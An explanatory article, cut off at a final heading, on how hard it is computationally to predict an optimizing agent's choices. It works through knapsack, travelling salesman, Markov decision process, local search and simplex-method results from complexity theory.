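# How hard it is to predict an optimizer's choices, compared with optimizing oneself

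## What does it mean to predict an optimizer?

An optimizer is an agent that chooses an option with the highest value among those allowed. Examples include a route planner that returns the shortest road between two towns and a buyer who always finds the best basket of goods within a budget. Predicting an optimizer means stating what it will choose before it makes or reveals the choice, and any procedure that does this is a predictor. A rival or the agent's designer might use a predictor, or the agent might use one on itself, to try to learn on Monday what it will choose on Friday. The subject comes up in computer science, economics and philosophy, and its central question is whether a predictor must do as much work as the agent.

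A short argument suggests that predicting an optimizer's exact choices requires access to at least its level of skill. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, makes the argument with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. So whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves, at least "without machine aid". A programmer with a copy of the program and a computer to run it on can still learn the moves in advance. The argument shows that an exact predictor has the agent's level of skill available, whether or not it comes from a machine. It doesn't establish how much work the predictor must do to get that skill, and it doesn't apply to predictions less specific than the exact move.

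### Four items and a sack

An instance is one concrete problem for the agent to solve. For example, the agent may have to choose which of four items to pack in a knapsack that holds a total weight of 10.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 23 | 4.6 |
| D | 4 | 16 | 4.0 |

The direct way to find the best pack is to try them all. Four items make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 packs, counting the empty one. Seven are too heavy, because A with B and A with C both weigh 11, and any three or more items weigh at least 14. The other nine fit. No single item is worth more than 30, and the pairs that fit are worth 46 (A and D), 47 (B and C), 40 (B and D) and 39 (C and D), so an optimizer packs B and C.

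A heuristic agent follows a quick rule instead of searching for the best option. A natural example is the greedy agent, which considers the items from highest to lowest value per unit of weight and packs each one that still fits. It takes A, which leaves room for 4 more units of weight. B and C no longer fit, but D does. The agent looks at each item once and ends up with A and D, worth 46, one point less than the best pack.

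Dynamic programming, a standard method, finds the optimum without listing every pack. It fills in a table of the best value achievable at each capacity from 0 to 10, first with only A available, then A and B, then A, B and C, and finally all four. Each entry takes one comparison, between leaving the new item out and putting it in, with the remaining room filled as well as the earlier items allow. At capacity 10, the best value from A and B is 30. Putting C in gives 23 plus the best use of the remaining 5, which is B at 24, for a total of 47, so C goes in. Putting D in leaves room for 6, which is best filled by A at 30. This gives the greedy pack, A and D, worth 46. The optimal pack, B and C, is worth 47, so D stays out.

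If C were worth 22, both of those packs would be worth 46, and knowing that the agent maximizes value would no longer be enough to predict which one it will choose. The agent needs a tie-breaking rule for picking among equally good options, such as taking the pack that comes first alphabetically. A predictor that doesn't know the rule can do all the arithmetic correctly and still name the wrong pack.

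### What there is to predict

Predicting an agent can mean any of four things. The most demanding is predicting its exact choice, here items B and C. A predictor may instead predict only one feature of the choice, such as whether A is in the pack, although the answers to enough well-chosen questions of this kind determine the entire pack. It may predict the value achieved, 47, without naming the items. Or it may give a probability for each possible choice, which is the most anyone can do when the agent chooses partly at random.

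A predictor can be wrong about an optimizer's choices and still be nearly right about the result. If a predictor uses the greedy rule as a quick guess at the optimizer's pack, it is wrong about all four items, because the rule packs A and D, the only two that the optimizer leaves behind. Yet its guess at the value is off by only about 2 percent, and it has the total weight exactly right. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a similar case, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure where the car will end up.

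A predictor's probabilities can reflect either randomness in the agent's choice or calculations the predictor hasn't done. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two packs, and the predictor can't foresee the toss, no amount of computing will improve on fifty-fifty. The optimizer with the four items doesn't choose randomly, so a predictor that gives each of the nine packs a one-in-nine chance hasn't worked out which one it will choose, and more computing would change those probabilities.

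### What the predictor has to go on

A predictor may know the items, the capacity, and that the agent maximizes value. This determines the agent's choice unless several options tie for best. The predictor doesn't need to know how the agent works internally, but the obvious way to use what it does know is to solve the same problem.

If the predictor knows the agent's program, it can run the program to see what the agent will choose. This also predicts how the agent breaks ties, and it works just as well on a greedy agent. Running the program takes as much computation as the agent's own deliberation, unless the predictor finds a shortcut.

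Or the predictor may know the agent's past choices. If the agent follows a fixed rule and has packed the same sack before, the predictor can look up the answer instead of calculating it. For a new sack, the record helps only as far as the predictor can guess the agent's rule from it, and several rules can fit the same record. For example, with a capacity of 11, the optimizer and the greedy agent both pack A and B, worth 54. A predictor that had seen only that choice couldn't tell which kind of agent made it, so it couldn't tell what the agent would pack with a capacity of 10.

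### Counting the work

Complexity theorists measure how a procedure's running time (the number of basic steps it takes) or memory use grows with the size of the instance, which is roughly the length of its written description. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, they usually measure the worst case, which is the largest number of steps the procedure needs on any instance of a given size. The worst-case instance may be far harder than a typical one.

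Each new item doubles the work of trying every pack. Sixty items make more than 10^18 packs, and a machine that checks a billion of them a second would need more than 36 years. The greedy rule only has to sort the list and go down it once. Its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as the square or the cube. Theorists treat a problem as solvable in practice if some procedure solves it in polynomial time, and they call the class of such yes-or-no problems P.

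Dynamic programming fills in a table with a row for each item and a column for each unit of capacity. Its running time is polynomial in the number of items and the capacity, but not in the size of the instance, which is the number of digits needed to write it down. Adding a digit to the end of the capacity and of each of the four weights lengthens the description by five digits but makes the table about ten times as wide. The method is therefore fast when the numbers are small, but no known method is fast on every knapsack.

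The yes-or-no version of the knapsack problem, whether some pack reaches a given value, belongs to a class called NP. Allender, Loui and Regan (2012) define P as the problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and NP as those whose solutions can be verified in polynomial time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates the difference with a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to assemble but is easy to check once assembled. Adding up the weights and values of B and C is enough to confirm that some pack is worth at least 47. Looking at one pack isn't enough to confirm that no pack is worth 48, and nobody knows a fast way to confirm claims like this in general. Predicting that an optimizer will pack B and C includes such a claim, because the optimizer would choose a more valuable pack if there were one.

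Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems with a reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast way to solve A using a solver for B, and it shows that B is at least as hard as A. Suppose we want to know whether some of the numbers 6, 5, 5 and 4 add up to exactly 10. We can turn each number into an item whose weight and value both equal that number, set the capacity at 10, and use a knapsack solver to check whether any pack is worth at least 10. The result also answers the number puzzle, so the knapsack problem is at least as hard as puzzles of this kind. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that these puzzles, along with 20 other problems, are as hard as anything in NP. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A fast procedure for one NP-complete problem would yield a fast procedure for all of them.

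PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical problem in the class alternates "there is" with "for every", as in whether a player has a move such that, for every reply, she has another good move, and so on. The hardest problems in the class are called PSPACE-complete.

Everything in P is in NP, and everything in NP is in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that each class is larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved even that PSPACE is larger than P. A proof that a prediction problem is NP-hard therefore shows that no polynomial-time procedure gets every instance right, provided that P and NP differ. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, and many knapsack problems that arise in practice are easy.

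Difficulty in this sense disappears when there is only one instance. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes an agent who must say whether a given number is prime. The agent wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. If the agent picks its program after seeing the number, the best program simply prints the right answer, "prime" or "not prime", and stops, but the agent doesn't know which answer is right. Similarly, the fastest correct predictor for the four-item sack prints "B and C" and does no arithmetic. Asking how much work prediction takes is therefore meaningful only across many instances, where we can compare how the running times of the agent and of a predictor that is right on all of them increase as the instances grow.

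### Agents that run out of time

An optimizer, as defined so far, may think for as long as it likes. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, ask what becomes of rationality when thinking takes time. A perfectly rational agent, in their definition, has the agent function

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

Here f is any rule that maps a history of observations to an action, and V(f, E) is the average value that f earns over a set E of environments. The formula doesn't require that any machine be able to compute f in time to act. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A chess program that searches every line to the end will choose the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long, so under tournament rules it runs out of time and loses.

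Letting the agent optimize its own deliberation doesn't rescue the definition, because working out what to think about also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. Their alternative, bounded optimality, moves the maximizing from actions to programs. Fix a machine M, and let L_M be the set of programs that M can run. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), with l ranging over L_M

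This is the program with the highest average utility on that machine, after accounting for losses from delay. Russell and Subramanian work out some simple cases in full. Suppose each second of computation reduces utility by c, and the machine has a set of decision procedures, each with expected quality q and running time t. The best program then runs the single procedure with the highest q − ct.

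Some invented numbers show the effect on the knapsack. Suppose that, over the sacks a machine has to pack, the greedy rule averages 46 and takes 1 second, while the full search averages 47 and takes 16. If each second subtracts 0.1 from the score, the greedy rule nets 45.9 and the full search 45.4. The full search does better only if the deduction is less than about 0.067 per second. At 0.1, an agent with just these two procedures does best to use the greedy rule, so it packs A and D when given the four-item sack. This agent has the best program for its machine but is not an optimizer. A hard limit on computation can have the same result as a deduction. Halpern and colleagues review models of both sorts, some that reduce an agent's utility when it computes more and others that cap its computation, for instance by allowing only a fixed number of internal states.

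An optimizer's choice depends only on the problem, except when options tie, but a bounded agent's choice also depends on its program. A predictor that has the program and a similar machine can run it in reasonable time, since a program that couldn't finish in time is unlikely to have been the best one. A predictor that knows only that the agent is bounded-optimal is much worse off, because it must first work out which program is best for the agent's machine. Russell and Subramanian define the best program exactly for tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, but admit that they are not yet ready to say which program it is.

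## Is predicting the best choice as hard as finding it?

Predicting the optimizer's pack is at least as hard as finding the best one, because anyone who can name that pack has solved the optimizer's problem, as with Deep Blue's moves. They can also solve the yes-or-no version of the problem, which is to decide whether any pack reaches a target value. *Welfare-Maximizing Pooled Testing* (2022) notes that, for maximization problems in general, this only requires comparing the value of the best solution with the target. The yes-or-no version is NP-complete, so a fast predictor that always named the right pack would give a fast procedure for every problem in NP.

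A predictor that always correctly predicts whether the agent will take the first item on the list is almost as hard to build as one that predicts the whole pack. With 60 items, it gives one yes or no instead of 60, but a few calls to it produce a best pack.

### Four questions about one sack

Call a procedure a one-question predictor if it can say, for any list of items and any capacity, whether the optimizer will take the first item. To solve a knapsack with it, ask about the first item. If the answer is yes, pack the item and subtract its weight from the capacity. If the answer is no, throw the item away. Then ask about the first item on the shorter list, with whatever capacity remains, and carry on until the list is empty. On the four-item sack, the questions go like this:

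| Question | Items left | Capacity left | What the agent would pack | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will it take A? | A, B, C, D | 10 | B and C, worth 47 | No |
| Will it take B? | B, C, D | 10 | B and C, worth 47 | Yes |
| Will it take C? | C, D | 5 | C, worth 23 | Yes |
| Will it take D? | D | 0 | Nothing | No |

The questioner sees only the last column, which is enough to recover the best pack, B and C. For the greedy agent, the answers to the same four questions would be yes, no, no and yes, which give the greedy pack, A and D. So the questioner can recover an optimal pack this way only because the agent is an optimizer.

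Finding the best choice from a list of n items takes n questions to the predictor, plus a trivial amount of other work. A predictor that answers one question therefore can't be faster than the fastest solver by more than a factor of about n. If the fastest possible solver took a year on the hardest sack of 60 items, the predictor would need about six days on at least one of the sacks it was asked about. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, so would the solver, and P would equal NP.

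The procedure works because answers about smaller sacks help with a larger one, a property theorists call self-reducibility. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (2022) describes it as the question of whether an instance is easy for someone who can easily solve other instances. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Such an assignment can be found by fixing one variable at a time and asking each time whether the rest is still satisfiable. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) gives the general definition, according to which search reduces to decision if a polynomial-time procedure can find a solution with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any instance of the yes-or-no problem in one step.

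According to *Beautiful Structures* (2014), some NP-complete problems can't be shrunk this way (they are not self-reducible) unless P equals NP. But because every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, a procedure that quickly decides every instance of any one NP-complete problem would also give fast search procedures for all of NP. *Average-Case Complexity* states this standard result.

A predictor that outputs only the value of the agent's pack is just as useful. It gives 47 for the full list and still gives 47 without A, so A can go. With A gone, removing B lowers the value to 39, and removing C instead lowers it to 40, so both have to stay. Removing D leaves the value at 47, so D can go too. These five calls again produce B and C. The value has to be exact at every step, because an error of one point could eliminate an item that belongs in the pack.

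### When several packs tie

The four-question procedure works even if the questioner doesn't know how the agent breaks ties, or if the agent breaks them differently each time. If the predictor's answer for an item is yes, the agent would choose a best pack that contains the item, so adding the item to any best pack for the smaller sack gives a best pack for the larger one. If the answer is no, the agent would choose a best pack without the item, so any best pack of the remaining items is also a best pack of all the items.

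The resulting pack is always optimal, but it may not be the one the agent would choose. Suppose a sack has room for one of three identical items, and the agent takes the middle one when choosing from three but the last one when choosing from two. The predictor answers that the agent won't take the first item. With that item removed, it answers that the agent won't take the second either, because the agent would take the last of the remaining two. So the procedure packs the third item, though the agent would have packed the second. The hardness argument still holds, because it only needs the procedure to find some optimal pack. To find the agent's own pack, a questioner can ask about every item in the original set, if the predictor can handle items other than the first.

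Shrinking the sack matters most when the question is whether an item belongs to *some* best pack. If C is worth 22, the pack of A and D ties with the pack of B and C, so each of the four items is in some best pack. Asking about each item with the original sack would get four yeses, but the four items together weigh 20, which is too much for the sack.

Chen and Toda's *On the Complexity of Computing Optimal Solutions* gives a way to ask all the questions at once, even when several solutions tie for best. It works for problems whose values stay small, such as finding the largest group of people who all know one another. The procedure first finds the best value and then adds random filters. Each filter picks some elements at random and admits only the solutions that contain an even number of them. With probability at least one quarter, exactly one best solution is left at some stage, and yes-or-no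 answers about its elements then identify it. Repeating the random draw makes failure very unlikely.

Chen and Toda also proved a hardness result that doesn't depend on how an agent breaks ties. They showed that, for several standard problems, computing any function that returns a best solution is at least as hard as answering a batch of NP questions.

### The exact difficulty

NP-hardness gives a lower bound on the difficulty of predicting an optimizer. To classify the problem exactly, theorists use the class P^NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by putting questions to an NP oracle, where each question can depend on earlier answers. FP^NP is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is a number or a solution.

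*The Polynomial Hierarchy*, a chapter of Christos Papadimitriou's complexity textbook, uses the travelling salesman problem to show the differences. The problem is to find the shortest tour, a round trip that visits every city on a list once.

| What the predictor must say about the agent's tour | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Whether its length is at most a given number | NP-complete |
| Whether its length is exactly a given number | DP-complete |
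| Its length | FP^NP-complete |
| The tour itself | FP^NP-complete |

DP is the class of problems where the answer is yes exactly when the answer to one NP question is yes and the answer to another is no. If all distances are whole kilometres, "the shortest tour is 100 kilometres long" means that some tour is at most 100 kilometres long and no tour is at most 99. All four problems are equivalent in the coarse sense that a polynomial-time procedure for any one would yield one for the rest. The full knapsack problem is also FP^NP-complete.

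With an NP oracle, a procedure can find the length of the shortest tour by binary search. Each question is whether some tour is shorter than the midpoint of the remaining range, and each answer halves that range. The number of questions is about the number of binary digits in the longest possible length. Finding the size of the largest group of mutual acquaintances among n people takes only about log n questions, because the answer lies between 1 and n. According to Chen and Toda's summary of his results, Krentel proved that computing the length of the shortest tour is strictly harder than computing the size of the largest such group, unless P equals NP.

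Krentel (1988), in *The complexity of optimization problems*, worked with a class of his own, OptP, which consists of the functions that give the best value in an optimization problem. For maximization, these are the functions

h(x) = max f(x, y), with y ranging over strings of length at most p(|x|)

In the knapsack, x is the list of items with the capacity, y is a pack, and f(x, y) is the value of the pack, or zero if it is too heavy. The function f must be computable in polynomial time, and p is a polynomial that limits how long a solution can be. An exact predictor of the optimizer's value computes h. Krentel compared such functions with what he called metric reductions. A function k reduces to h if

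k(x) = g1(h(g2(x)), x)

where g1 and g2 are computable in polynomial time. In other words, g2 translates the instance, a single call to h gives a value, and g1 translates that value back. Everything in FP^NP reduces in this way to the hardest problems in OptP. One call to an exact predictor of an optimizer's value on such a problem can therefore replace a long series of NP questions.

It can even be hard to tell whether the tie-breaking rule matters. *On the complexity of unique solutions* (Papadimitriou, 1982) showed that deciding whether a travelling salesman instance has only one optimal tour is complete for P^NP, also called Δ2P. With an NP oracle, a procedure could find the shortest length and then check whether two different tours achieve it. Without one, a predictor that knows only that the agent minimizes distance has no fast general way to tell whether this determines the agent's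 tour.

### Predicting one variable

Reith and Vollmer, in *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae*, classified the exact complexity of a one-question predictor for an agent that never faces ties. The agent must set the variables x1 to xn to 0 or 1 so that a formula is true. It prefers the assignment that comes first in dictionary order, which means making x1 zero if possible, then x2 zero if possible, and so on. For the formula "(x1 or x2) and (if x2 then x3)", the agent can set x1 to 0, but then x2 must be 1, and so x3 must be 1 too.

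Predicting whether x1 will be 0 takes a single NP question, namely whether any satisfying assignment has x1 at 0. Predicting the last variable is harder, because it can depend on all the earlier ones. Krentel had shown that for unrestricted formulas this problem is P^NP-complete. Reith and Vollmer asked what happens when the formula may use only certain types of clause, and found that the problem is then either in P or still P^NP-complete, with nothing in between. It is in P if all the clause types share at least one of these properties:

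- Horn: each clause amounts to conditions with at most one variable that doesn't have a "not" in front of it, such as "if x and y, then z".
- Anti-Horn: the conditions have at most one variable with a "not".
- Bijunctive: the conditions involve one or two variables each.
- Affine: the conditions fix whether the number of 1s among certain variables is odd or even.
- 0-valid: setting every variable to 0 satisfies every clause. The agent then always chooses all zeros. This property only helps if the formula can't contain the constants 0 and 1 in place of variables.

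For the first four classes, Reith and Vollmer find the best assignment one variable at a time. They set the variable to 0, test whether the formula is still satisfiable, and switch to 1 if it isn't. Each test is fast, and fixing variables keeps the formula in its class. Predicting the last variable is easy for exactly the same classes as finding the whole assignment. So within this framework, if P and NP differ, no restriction on the formulas makes the last variable easy to predict while leaving the full search hard.

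An agent's choice can be hard to predict even when an acceptable option is trivial to find. Reith and Vollmer give an example in which each clause contains three variables and requires either that all three are 1, or that exactly one of the first two is 1 and the third is 0. Setting every variable to 1 always satisfies every clause, but finding the first satisfying assignment in dictionary order is as hard as the general problem.

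### Checking a prediction

As with a predicted pack, a predicted tour's total is easy to compute, but it is hard to confirm that no other tour is shorter. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, proved that deciding whether a given tour is suboptimal is NP-complete. Deciding whether it is optimal is therefore coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to verify.

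Their proof starts from a map of n towns and a path along its roads that visits every town once, where no road joins the two ends of the path. They first show that, even when such a path is given, it is NP-complete to decide whether the roads allow a full circuit, which visits every town once and returns to the start. They then turn the map into a travelling salesman problem by setting the distance between two towns at 1 if a road joins them and at 2 if not. Joining the ends of the path gives a tour with n − 1 steps of length 1 and one step of length 2, so its total length is n + 1. Any shorter tour must have length n and use only roads, which makes it a full circuit. The given tour is therefore suboptimal exactly when a full circuit exists.

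The same construction shows that it is hard to predict whether a given link appears in some optimal tour. If the map has a circuit, no optimal tour uses the link between the two ends of the path. If it has no circuit, closing the path with that link gives an optimal tour. Anyone who could predict whether the link appears in some optimal tour could therefore tell whether the map has a circuit.

Anyone can refute a wrong prediction by pointing to a better choice, such as B and C when the prediction is that an optimizer will pack A and D. Correct predictions have no such short proof in general, unless NP equals coNP, which most researchers doubt. Clients who buy predictions of an optimizer's choices may therefore be unable to tell in advance whether the predictions are right, even if they know every detail of the agent's problem.

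### Long plans and large boards

So far the agent has made one choice. Many agents instead plan a sequence of choices under uncertainty, which theorists model as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It then collects a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a)(s′). Value iteration, a method that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, finds the best plan by working backwards from the end. If v_n(s) is the most that the agent can expect to earn from state s with n steps left, then

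v_n(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a)(s′) v_(n−1)(s′) ], with v_0(s) = 0

The sum runs over the possible next states, and γ discounts later rewards. With n steps left, the optimizer takes an action that maximizes the bracketed expression.

For example, suppose an agent can earn 1 a day by working, or train for a day without pay and then earn 3 on every later day, with no discounting. With one day left, it works. With two days left, it trains, because training earns a total of 3 and working earns 2. Here a predictor can see that training first is also better over any longer horizon, so it can name the first action for a horizon of a million days without repeating the calculation a million times.

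No such shortcut works for every process. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a given action is an optimal first step in a plan of H steps is EXPTIME-complete when H is written in binary. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in the size of the instance. The result depends on the binary notation, in which each extra digit roughly doubles the number of steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown in 1987 that the question is solvable in polynomial time if H is at most polynomial in the size of the process, but they left the general case open.

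Value iteration stores only one number per state, but it can still need a lot of memory because, as Balaji and colleagues point out, a value that halves at every step soon needs exponentially many digits. Their theorem also limits how much a predictor can gain from patterns in the agent's behaviour. If every process had an optimal plan that was both short to describe and simple enough to simulate with a small model, a machine could try all such plans in polynomial memory, and EXPTIME would equal PSPACE.

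Discounting can make the agent's plan much easier to predict. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) shows that, for agents with no final step, value iteration finds an optimal plan in polynomial time for any fixed discount factor γ below 1. Distant rewards then count for so little that the procedure can stop early. The bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1.

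In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved a similar result for chess, though it concerns the outcome of a game. They showed that chess on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. The task, according to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, is to determine the winner from an arbitrary position, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) sketches the proof. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from a game, already known to be EXPTIME-complete, in which two players take turns changing the value of a logical variable. For each variable they built a small arrangement of chess pieces that acts as a switch, so that White has a forced win exactly when the first player does in the original game.

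This makes it hard to predict the result of a game between two perfect players, but it doesn't directly settle how hard it is to predict one of their moves. Someone with a move predictor could learn the winner by playing the game out, but that might take exponentially many moves. The theorem of Balaji and colleagues is closer to the one-question predictor's task, because it is about a single action.

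### How far the proofs reach

The results about P^NP, OptP and optimal tours depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. The EXPTIME results don't, because theorists have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P. So no polynomial-time procedure can answer every question about long-horizon plans or the winner in n × n chess. The chess result is about a family of games on ever larger boards, and it doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 game.

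These are also worst-case results, and many optimizers face easy problems. A route planner that looks for the shortest road between two towns solves a problem in P, so a predictor with the same map can name the route quickly. Even the travelling salesman problem has easy instances. The textbook chapter notes that if the cities are the corners of a convex polygon, the shortest tour is the perimeter. Having many options doesn't by itself make a choice hard to predict. Fraenkel points out that nim, a game in which players take counters from heaps, can have more possible moves than chess but has a very easy winning strategy.

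The four-question procedure also requires the predictor to be right about every sack it is given. If it were right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would answer 60 questions without a mistake only about 55 percent of the time. A predictor that is usually right, or right about part of the choice, might therefore need much less computation than an exact one.

These theorems also don't describe a fast agent that is hard to predict. If P and NP differ, no agent can find the best way to pack every knapsack in polynomial time, so the hardest knapsacks are difficult for both the predictor and the agent. Prediction can be harder than the agent's own task only if that task is easier than finding the best packing. For example, the agent might need to find any one of several acceptable solutions, while the predictor has to say which one the agent will reach.

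## Can predicting an agent be harder than doing its task?

Predicting an agent can be harder than doing its task if the task has several acceptable answers and it is hard to tell which one the agent will reach. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) gives a simple example. Local search is a common way to attack hard optimization problems. The agent starts with any solution, repeatedly moves to a better "neighbour" (a solution that differs by some small change), and stops when no neighbour is better. This final solution is a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall.

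The agent in the example searches through the ways of setting n variables in a logical formula to true or false. Each setting, written as a string of 1s and 0s, is a binary number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Each number except 0 has one neighbour, the number just below it. A setting's score is its number, except that any setting that makes the formula true scores 0. The agent starts at 2^n − 1 and tries to lower its score, so it counts down until it reaches a setting that makes the formula true. With three variables and a formula that only setting 5 makes true, it goes from 7 to 6 to 5 and stops. If no setting makes the formula true, it ends at 0.

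Since 0 has no neighbours, it is always a local optimum, so anyone can name it as an acceptable answer. But predicting whether the agent will end at 0 is NP-hard, because it amounts to deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. (We can assume that setting 0 doesn't make the formula true, which is easy to check.) Johnson and colleagues also give a reason to expect such gaps in other problems. If an agent can always quickly find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none, then finding *some* local optimum can't be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP.

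Schäffer and Yannakakis (1991), in *Simple Local Search Problems That Are Hard to Solve*, extended this to more natural problems. In one, the agent splits a network into two groups, moving one node at a time to maximize the total weight of the links between them. Predicting where the agent will end up is PSPACE-complete. They used a stricter kind of reduction, which preserves the agent's route as well as its possible stopping points. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues, in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, point out that such problems can have starting points from which every sequence of improvements is exponentially long.

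In all these examples the predictor can run the agent's program from the same starting point, so prediction needn't take much longer than the agent does. But the countdown agent may take 2^n steps. The proofs show that predicting an agent can be harder than doing its task when the agent does the task in a roundabout way. In practice local search usually stops soon, as Johnson and colleagues note, and running it is then a quick way to predict it.

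### Linear programs and the simplex method

The gap is wider for linear programs, because there the task is in P. A linear program asks for numbers that maximize a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. The knapsack problem becomes a linear program if the agent may pack fractions of items. For the four items from earlier and a capacity of 10, the agent maximizes

30a + 24b + 23c + 16d, subject to 6a + 5b + 5c + 4d ≤ 10

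where a, b, c and d are the fractions packed, each between 0 and 1. The best pack is all of A and four-fifths of B, worth 49.2. Khachiyan's ellipsoid algorithm of 1979 was the first to solve every linear program in polynomial time.

The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in the late 1940s, is older and works differently. The allowed solutions form a solid with flat faces, and if a best solution exists, at least one is at a corner. The method starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until no edge leads to an improvement. This is local search, but in these problems every local optimum is also a best solution overall.

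When several edges lead to better corners, a pivot rule decides between them. Dantzig's rule picks the variable with the largest reduced cost, which is the rate at which the total value rises as that variable increases:

rc(i) = c_i − c_B · A_B⁻¹ A_i

Here c_i is the value of one unit of variable i. The second term is the value lost because the variables already in use (the basis B) have to change to make room for it. From the empty sack, the reduced costs of the four items are their values, so the rule packs item A first. It then packs item B, which has the next highest value, until the sack is full. Packing all of item C would add 23 but displace 5 units of weight from item B, worth 24, so item C has a reduced cost of −1. Item D's is −3.2, so the method stops.

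Suppose A were worth 28.8, so that A and B had the same value per unit of weight. Dantzig's rule would still end with all of A and four-fifths of B, while a rule that started with B would end with all of B and five-sixths of A. Both packs would be worth 48. A predictor that solved the linear program by some other method would learn that the agent will get 48, but not which of these packs it will choose.

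In this example, the predictor can find out by following two steps of the method. In *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, Fearnley and Savani (2014) proved that there is no fast way in general, unless P equals PSPACE. Given a linear program, a starting corner and a variable, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the variable is in the basis of the solution that Dantzig's rule reaches. A predictor needs only polynomial memory, because it can follow the path while storing only the current corner. But the path can be exponentially long, as Klee and Minty showed in the 1970s.

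### How a path can carry out a computation

Fearnley and Savani's proof uses Markov decision processes, where a policy fixes one action for each state. Policy iteration improves a policy step by step. It works out the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there, and then gives each action a at a state s a score:

Appeal(a) = r(a) + Σ p(s′, a) Val(s′) − Val(s)

The appeal of an action a is the gain from taking a once and following the old policy afterwards. Switching to any action with positive appeal improves the policy, and when no such action is left, the policy is optimal. For suitable processes, switching one action at a time is the same as running the simplex method on a certain linear program. *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules* (Disser, Loho and colleagues, 2025) sets out the correspondence, in which actions are variables, policies are corners,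 and appeals are reduced costs. Always switching to the action with the highest appeal is therefore Dantzig's rule.

Fearnley and Savani build a process in which these switches simulate a computer with limited memory. They represent one step of the computer as a circuit F, which turns a string of n bits into another string of n bits. It is PSPACE-complete to say what a given bit will be after 2^n steps. The process contains a clock and two copies of the circuit:

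- The clock has two special states whose values differ by a fixed amount. Which of them is higher changes at every tick, and the clock goes through 2^n phases before it stops. Melekopoglou and Condon had designed the original version to make Dantzig's rule take exponentially many steps.
- In each phase, one copy of the circuit computes F from the bits it holds, and the other copy then stores the result. At the next tick they swap roles. Each gate has a state whose value is high when the gate is true and low when it is false.

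To make the switches happen in the right order, Fearnley and Savani make some actions unreliable. Such an action works with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent can keep trying without penalty, so it eventually gets the full benefit, but the action's appeal is multiplied by p. An action that would raise a state's value by 100 but works with probability 0.005 has an appeal of only 0.5. The clock's switches have appeals between 0.25 and 0.5, and the circuit's computing and copying steps have appeals of at least 3.5, so Dantzig's rule always finishes the circuit's work before the clock ticks.

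After the clock stops, a switch with an appeal of 0.2 makes the two options at one state equally valuable. The agent then has no reason to change its choice there, and that choice records one bit of the computer's final result. Both options are optimal, so solving the linear program some other way doesn't reveal the bit.

### When only one answer is best

If the linear program has a single best solution, the agent's final choice is still easy to predict, because every correct solver gives the same answer and the predictor can use a fast one. Fearnley and Savani acknowledge this, and mention that small changes to the numbers might leave a program that has several best solutions with only one. But even when the best solution is unique, the steps the agent takes to reach it can be hard to predict. Fearnley and Savani also proved that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether Dantzig's rule will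 *ever* bring a given variable into the basis, and this result doesn't depend on ties.

*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) proves a similar result for gradient descent, a standard way to train machine-learning models. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's weights by a small step that reduces the error on the current data point. The paper shows how to choose the data so that repeatedly cycling through it in the same order makes the weights carry out any computation that needs only polynomial memory. Predicting whether the first weight will ever be positive is therefore PSPACE-hard. Yet in the paper's examples for one common type of classifier, the weights also approach a fixed point that is the best solution for the data, so it is easy to predict them roughly and hard only to predict their fine detail.

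### A long path that is easy to predict

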